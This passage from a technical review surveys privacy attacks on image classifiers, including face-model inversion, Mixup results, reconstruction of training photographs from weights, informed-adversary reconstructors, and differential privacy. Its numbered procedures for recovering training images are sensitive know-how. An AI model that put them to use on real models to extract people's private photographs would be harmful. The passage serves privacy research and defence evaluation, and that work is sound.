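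The formula failed at first. When the same three researchers, Smith and colleagues, applied it to 32 networks with other kinds of training, the measure of fit fell from 0.95 to 0.32. Refitting the coefficients to their own versions of the original defences raised the fit on those 32 networks to 0.60. Using the strongest attack and the adversarially trained evaluator raised it to 0.74 and reduced the typical error from 28 percentage points to 16. This supports the idea that standard attacks had hidden a more general relationship, but an error of 16 points is too large to certify any particular network as safe. No other group has yet confirmed the relationship.

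Peng and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. They measured how much of a classifier's gradient lies in directions that the generator can follow. The score is 1 if all of it does, and in ordinary networks it is only slightly higher than for random noise. The gradients of robust networks tend to trace visible features such as eyes and mouths, so these networks should score higher. To test whether a higher score makes a network easier to invert, they fine-tuned a face classifier to raise its score.

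| Network | Alignment score in training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

Attack accuracy rose by less than three points and then fell by eleven. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to the network's lower test accuracy. That is plausible, but the results still give only weak support for the mechanism. Smith and colleagues used a similar score to predict leakage, and it explained less than a tenth of the variation in leakage across the 32 networks. Trap-MID had one of the lowest scores, 0.011, but the strongest version of PPA still reached 87.3% against it. Peng and colleagues' work is more convincing as a way of improving attacks. They raised PPA's attack accuracy against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub from 81.51% to 93.76% by averaging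 the gradient over 50 slightly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of each generated face.

Two other experiments by Torp and colleagues help show what a failed inversion can prove. In the first, they shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so that each "person" was a random mixture of people. A ResNet-152 can fit such labels only by memorising the photographs, and theirs gave the assigned label for 99.6% of them. PPA nevertheless produced faces far from any photograph in the targeted class, at a distance of 1.249 compared with 0.768 for a normal network. With shuffled labels, no class has a typical face for the attack to recover. The failed inversion therefore did not reveal that the network had stored a great deal about individual photographs.

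In the second experiment, Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photograph before training. PPA still reached an attack accuracy of 59.2%, close to the 63.4% for the undefended network that they had stopped early. They describe this as reconstructing training data that the network had never seen, but the network could not have leaked pixels it never received. More accurately, the remaining pixels were enough to teach the network what identifies each person, and the generator supplied the rest of the face. Attack accuracy can therefore be high even when the attack recovers very little of any actual photograph.

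### Conflicting results for Mixup

Mixup is a common training technique that blends pairs of photographs and their labels:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

With λ = 0.7, the network learns to assign a probability of 70% to one person and 30% to another when given an image that overlays the two.

Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup, which blends training photographs and their labels, as a defence that does not make the classifier falsely certain. On FaceScrub with a ResNet-152, it reduced PPA's attack accuracy from 85.93% to 10.93% and lowered test accuracy by 1.75 points. The classifier's average confidence on strangers fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of their eight combinations of data, network and attack. Softer labels alone do not explain the drop in attack accuracy, because ordinary label smoothing,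 which softens labels without blending photographs, gave an attack accuracy of 86.27%.

Smith and colleagues got a very different result with the same dataset, architecture and standard attack. Standard PPA had an attack accuracy of 48.8% on their Mixup network, and the strongest version had 90.6%, only about six points lower than on the undefended network.

The two groups' scores already differed by almost 38 points before anyone changed the attack, so the results don't establish that the adaptive attack refuted Mixup. The groups had also trained their networks differently. Mixup draws λ at random for each pair of photographs, from a Beta distribution with a setting α that controls how evenly it mixes them. Zhang and colleagues used α = 2.5, and Smith and colleagues used 0.4. On average, the fainter photograph makes up about 33% of the blend at 2.5 and 16% at 0.4. At the lower setting, many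 of the blends are almost entirely one photograph, so the network's training is closer to normal. The two networks' accuracies also differ, at 94.64% and 97.1%.

The results are compatible. Smith and colleagues showed that mild Mixup offers little protection against a better attack. Zhang and colleagues showed that strong Mixup resists standard attacks. However, they chose α = 2.5 using the same network and collection that gave their best-known result, and they tested no adaptive attack. The modified PPA still needs to be run against a network trained with α = 2.5.

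There is reason to expect the attack to recover at least some of the lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues saw smaller gradients and less progress towards the target with Mixup, which could mean that the search was failing while the information was still in the network. But heavy blending may change what the network learns about each face, and a different loss would not undo that.

The answer also matters for the proposed link between robustness and leakage. Zhang and colleagues' Mixup network recognised 75.6% of faces after changes of up to 0.0005, compared with 84.7% for their ordinary network, so it gained a lot of apparent protection with only a modest loss of robustness. Strong Mixup is an important exception to the pattern that Torp and colleagues found if it withstands adaptive attacks; otherwise, its resistance was another failure of the standard attack.

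### Applying these results to DeepInversion

The face experiments differ from the nasty-teacher comparison in several ways that limit what we can infer from them. For example, a good likeness of a person is itself a privacy harm, but a more recognisable CIFAR-10 bird would reveal very little about any training photograph, even if its attack accuracy were high.

PPA also starts with a generator that can already produce faces, so when a defence misleads it, it usually produces a realistic picture of the wrong person. DeepInversion has no such generator, so a similar failure may appear as noise or mixed features. One could attack a nasty teacher through a generator trained on other animals and vehicles. Ho and colleagues ran a similar attack on an undefended ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 as the attacker's public data. Attack accuracy was 66% when measured with the usual evaluator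 and 45% when measured with Gemini. Clear pictures from such an attack on a nasty teacher would show that the network can still guide a search towards its classes, although much of the detail would come from the generator.

DeepInversion's search may also fail differently from PPA's. PPA relies almost entirely on the classifier's scores to guide it, so it stalls when those scores reach their maximum. DeepInversion also matches the stored batch-normalisation statistics, and that part of its loss can keep changing the image after the classifier is certain, so false certainty might do less to stop it.

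The nasty teacher's training also doesn't necessarily produce false certainty. Its softened scores tend to have extra peaks, so an attacker might need to sharpen the scores rather than soften them. In the earlier example, the real cat photograph had a cross-entropy of 0.127, which the search could reduce by moving away from the photograph. Softening the scores would make this problem worse. Sharpening them with a temperature of 0.25 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.0003, so moving away could reduce it very little. But sharper scores can also make the search stop early, as they did with ordinary face networks, so an attacker would have to try a range of temperatures.

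These uncertainties are easy to reduce. Anyone with the released CIFAR-10 networks could measure the nasty teacher's confidence on images of objects outside its ten classes, then repeat DeepInversion at several temperatures and step sizes.

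## Recovering individual training images and what privacy training guarantees

*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) tested two attacks on the same small classifiers. Ordinary inversion gave blurry pictures, probably averages of each class, even after 40,000 attempts with different starting points and settings. The other attack recovered dozens of individual training photographs, slightly noisy but easy to match with the originals. Anyone who had judged these networks by their inversion images would have wrongly concluded that the photographs were safe.

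That comparison used a simpler inversion method than DeepInversion, which requires batch normalisation that these networks lack. Even a better inversion method would have searched for inputs that the trained network scores highly, and a training photograph does not necessarily score highly. Record reconstruction instead searches for the training images that could have produced the network's particular weights.

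### Solving for the photographs from the weights

The method of Haim and colleagues relies on a theorem about long training. It covers networks that sort images into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and whose output grows by a fixed power when all the weights grow by the same factor. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, further gradient descent pushes its weights towards a solution of a known problem: find the smallest weights that give every image an output of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Apart from their overall scale, the weights θ then approach a point where

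$$\theta=\sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

Here Φ is the network's output, $x_i$ a training image, $y_i$ its label, and $\lambda_i$ a multiplier that measures how much the image matters to the solution. The multiplier is zero unless the image is on the margin, meaning that the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 for it.

In the simplest classifier, the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its gradient with respect to the weights is the image itself. Suppose each image has two pixels and the trained weights are (0.5, 0.5).

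| Image | Label | Output | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B = (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| C = (3, 1) | +1 | 2 | 0 |

The sum is 0.25 × (1, 1) − 0.25 × (−1, −1) = (0.5, 0.5), as the formula requires. Image C is not on the margin and contributes nothing to the weights, so no attack based on this formula can recover it.

The attacker knows θ and has to find the images and multipliers:

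1. Create at least twice as many random candidate images as the training set is likely to contain, and label half of them +1 and half −1.
2. Compute the right-hand side of the formula and measure its squared distance from the real weights.
3. Add penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the possible range.
4. Change the candidates and multipliers by gradient descent to reduce the total, and repeat.

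The main experiments used 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10, labelled as animals or vehicles, and a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The network has about 4.07 million weights, each giving one equation. With 1,000 candidate images, there are about 3.07 million unknown pixels and multipliers, so the attacker has more equations than unknowns.

The conditions favoured the attack. Haim and colleagues trained for a million passes and started the first layer from unusually small weights, which improved the reconstructions. The classifier was only 77.6% accurate on new images. They also ran the attack 100 times with different settings and picked the best candidates by comparing them with the real photographs, which an attacker would not have. Reconstruction became harder as the training set grew, and they left convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, to future work.

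*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to other losses. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to a more realistic case, in which an owner takes a large public image network, leaves it unchanged, and trains a small classifier on its features. Oz and colleagues recovered feature vectors from classifiers trained on 100 photographs, then inverted the public network to turn these vectors into 224 × 224 pixel pictures. Most of the classifiers were more than 95% accurate. Many of the pictures clearly resembled a particular training photograph in content, though they were not exact copies. To choose candidates without the real photographs, Oz and colleagues grouped similar candidates from many runs and inverted one representative of each group.

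The optimiser used to train a network also affects how well its training images can be reconstructed. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) compared plain gradient descent with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimiser designed for weight matrices. Each optimiser has its own version of the optimality conditions, so they adapted the attack to each one. The table shows the average structural similarity (SSIM) of the 30 best reconstructions from classifiers of animals and vehicles. They count a reconstruction as recognisable if its SSIM is above 0.4.

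| Training images | Gradient descent | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.449 | 0.181 | 0.585 |
| 100 | 0.623 | 0.149 | 0.698 |
| 500 | 0.234 | 0.137 | 0.613 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.419 |

The 30 best are more than half of the smallest training set but only 3% of the largest, so the rows understate how much harder the attack becomes. The theoretical explanation for Adam's low scores is that its optimality conditions depend only on which weights are largest and on their signs, which leaves the images poorly determined. Habani and colleagues stress that this is not a formal privacy guarantee, and another kind of attack might succeed.

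All these networks are tiny by current standards. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes such attacks as limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks. Nobody in this line of work has recovered training images from a network comparable to a ResNet-34 trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

### When several training sets fit the same weights

Even a perfect solution of the equations may not be the real training set. In the two-pixel example, one can replace image A with two images, (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), each with a multiplier of 0.125. The sum is still (0.5, 0.5), and both new images are on the margin, so nothing in the weights distinguishes the false training set from the true one.

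Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that the same trick works in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network behaves like a weighted sum of pixels as long as the same units stay active, so an attacker can split one image into two, or merge two into one, and the equations will still hold. False training sets can be arbitrarily far from the real one if the training images do not span the whole space of possible images, and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs cannot span that space because it has 3,072 dimensions.

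The most distant of these false sets contain impossible pixel values, so an attacker who knows that the data are ordinary pictures can rule them out. Refael and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on such knowledge. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin and started the search at various distances. The final losses were nearly identical, between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance got further from 1. They also added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images before training. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few images, and with a shift of 5, it failed.

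They suggest keeping such a shift secret as a defence, but concede that an attacker might work it out from the network. That seems likely, because the network works properly only on shifted images, so anyone who uses it needs either the shift or a file with the shift built in.

Their theory also implies that longer training makes the attack less reliable, whereas Haim and colleagues found that it improved the reconstructions. The two results concern attackers who know different amounts about the data. Longer training makes the weights satisfy the equations more exactly. This allows more false solutions when the attacker knows nothing about the data, but it gives a more accurate target to an attacker who starts the search in the right range.

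The ambiguity depends on the network's activation function. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose units raise their input to a fixed power. With a power of 1, the weights determine only a weighted sum of the training images. With a power of 2, they determine a table of how pixels vary together. With a power of 3 or more, they can determine every image on the margin exactly, provided the images are independent and of equal length and the network is wide enough. At a power of 3, their condition requires at least *d*(*d* + 1)/2 hidden units for images with *d* pixel values, or 4.7 million for CIFAR-10. This width is very large for photographs, although Shen and colleagues call it moderate.

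Guarantees of success exist for another simplified case, the random feature model, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the last layer learns. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) finds that reconstruction becomes possible when the number of trained weights far exceeds the number of pixel values in the whole training set. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that a particular attack then recovers every image approximately, with high probability, if the attacker can solve the search exactly. The proof requires a width that grows at least with the fourth power of the number of images, so the guarantee does not cover networks of realistic size, though the attack may work at much smaller widths.

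Wynne (2025) states the limit more generally in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*. If a model depends on its training data only through some summary, an attacker can recover at most that summary. A reconstruction may therefore fail because the model lacks the information, but showing this for a particular network takes more than a failed attack.

### An attacker who knows every photograph but one

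In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) studied a far better-informed attacker, who has the trained network, the training procedure, and every training record except one, and tries to recover the missing record. The assumption is unrealistic, but a defence that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones.

Suppose the released model is only the average brightness of five photographs, 0.46, and the attacker knows that four of the brightness values add up to 1.7. The fifth must then be 5 × 0.46 − 1.7 = 0.6. Balle and colleagues derive a similar exact formula for linear and logistic regression, and it works whether or not the model has overfitted its data. The example also shows that averaging alone does not guarantee that batch-normalisation statistics are safe, although the subtraction would not be exact for a real file, where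 the statistics are running estimates from random batches.

For neural networks there is no such formula, and the attacker learns the relationship by experiment:

1. Take a photograph that was not in the training set, add it to the known records, and train a network exactly as the owner did.
2. Repeat this with thousands of other photographs, so that each trained network is paired with the photograph that made it different.
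3. Train a further network, the reconstructor, to take in a trained network's weights and output its photograph.
4. Apply the reconstructor to the released network.

Balle and colleagues tested this on a fully connected MNIST network with about 8,000 weights and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with about 55,000. They measured the mean squared error between each reconstruction and the missing image, and compared it with the error of the most similar image the attacker already had. A reconstruction with a lower error than that image must contain information from the released network.

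| Setting | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees only part of the weights | 0.0124 | 0.0257 |
| Attacker sees only the network's logits | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Released network uses ReLU | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker does not know the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

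The attack still worked on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 known training images, so one photograph among many can leave a recoverable trace. However, the CIFAR-10 classifiers were only about 40% to 50% accurate, and the reconstructor for the smaller one needed 226 million weights. The attack also failed completely when the attacker did not know the classifier's random starting weights. Training 500 networks with different starting weights for each of 10,000 images did not help. Owners usually choose these weights at random and do not publish them, but the starting weights are public when someone fine-tunes a public network.

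*Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a related attack on transfer-learned classifiers that does not need the exact starting weights. One version had a true-positive rate of 17.1% and a false-positive rate of 4.4% on CIFAR-10 classifiers. False positives became more common as the training set grew.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record, whatever attack they use. It applies to a training procedure *M* that involves randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set of outcomes *E*,

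$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta$$

δ, often set to 0.00001, allows for a small probability of failure. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 1% chance when Anna's photograph is left out of the training data can have at most a 2.7% chance when it is included. This limit applies to any outcome, including an attacker's program printing her photograph.

Privacy training usually computes a separate gradient for each photograph, shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise to the sum. The length limit keeps any one photograph from moving the weights far in one step, and the noise hides the effect it still has.

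The guarantee also covers membership inference. A simple version of this attack checks whether the network's loss on a given photograph is unusually low, which suggests that the photograph was in the training set. *ImpMIA* instead searches a pool of candidates for the photographs that best satisfy the optimality conditions. Membership inference is easier than reconstruction because the attacker has to recognise a photograph rather than produce it.

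Balle and colleagues show that if an attacker could reconstruct a record with probability κ before seeing the model, the probability afterwards is at most κe^ε. The table applies the guarantee with δ = 0.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest certainty about membership, starting from 50% | Highest chance of reconstruction, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 in a million |
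| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7 in a million |
| 2.9 | 18.2 | 94.8% | 18 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.3% |

An ε of 8 gives almost no protection against membership inference, but still makes reconstruction unlikely if the attacker had little idea of the photograph beforehand. Balle and colleagues found that even large values of ε stopped their attack on MNIST with a negligible loss of model accuracy. At smaller values of ε, the reconstructor produced realistic digits that were completely wrong, so neither a clear image nor a distorted one proves whether training data leaked.

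Differential privacy does not hide what many records have in common. Removing one of the 5,000 horse images in CIFAR-10's training set hardly changes what a network learns about horses, so a private network can still reveal what a typical horse looks like. The bound for a group of photographs comes from applying the inequality once per photograph. For 100 photographs of Anna at ε = 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to usefully limit what the network reveals about her face.

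In two experiments from 2019, inversion attacks still worked on classifiers trained with differential privacy. *GAMIN* showed that a black-box attack succeeded against a digit classifier trained with ε = 2.9. Yuheng Zhang and colleagues reported that differential privacy did little to stop an early generative attack on digit classifiers. They used digits because they could not train useful face-recognition networks with differential privacy. Balle and colleagues' later results are consistent with these findings because they concern the recovery of one record, not the likeness of a class. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the two harms coincide only in extreme cases, such as when every member of a class is in the training sample.

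An owner could protect Anna's likeness by counting all her photographs as a single record. But the network would then have to behave almost the same whether or not it had trained on her. If a network for 530 people would pick her label by chance 0.19% of the time without her photographs, then training on them at ε = 1 could raise that to at most 0.51%, which is too low for the network to recognise her.

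### Individual photographs in a nasty teacher

The nasty teacher's loss function doesn't limit the influence of any one photograph, and the method adds no noise to hide that influence, so it gives no guarantee of differential privacy. Each photograph affects the nasty teacher both directly and through the frozen normal network, which learned from the same photographs. To get that guarantee, an owner would have to train both networks with differential privacy and count the privacy loss of both.

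Nor does the loss remove the kind of equation that Haim and colleagues exploit. If the owner uses weight decay, a common penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large weights, the total gradient is zero once training has fully converged, and therefore

$$\theta=-\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_i\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss for photograph *i*. This holds for the nasty loss as well as for cross-entropy. The attacker does not even need the frozen network, because its effect on each photograph's gradient amounts to one unknown multiplier per class.

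Solving these equations for a real nasty teacher would be very hard. A ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, while the CIFAR-10 training photographs contain 154 million pixel values, so the equations cannot determine the whole training set without other information about the images. Batch normalisation also makes each photograph's loss depend on the others in its batch, and training never converges exactly. But the normal ResNet-34 presents the same obstacles, so the defence does not cause them.

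The attack by Balle and colleagues would adapt to the defence automatically, since the attacker would train the thousands of comparison networks with the nasty loss. The reconstructor would then learn from networks with similarly misleading scores, so such scores might not hinder it. Changing only the last layer might not help either. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions from the convolutional layers alone were slightly better than the nearest known image. The attacker would still need to know the starting weights, which would protect the owner as it does with an ordinary network.

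Membership inference is a more practical test for networks of this size. One could run the same attacks on the normal and the nasty ResNet-34, using CIFAR-10 training photographs and an equal number of test photographs, and compare how often each attack correctly distinguishes training from test photographs. The nasty network's extra peaks might hide the low loss that usually identifies training photographs. But the network learned to produce those peaks on its training photographs, and if they are more pronounced there than on new ones, they would give the attacker an additional clue.
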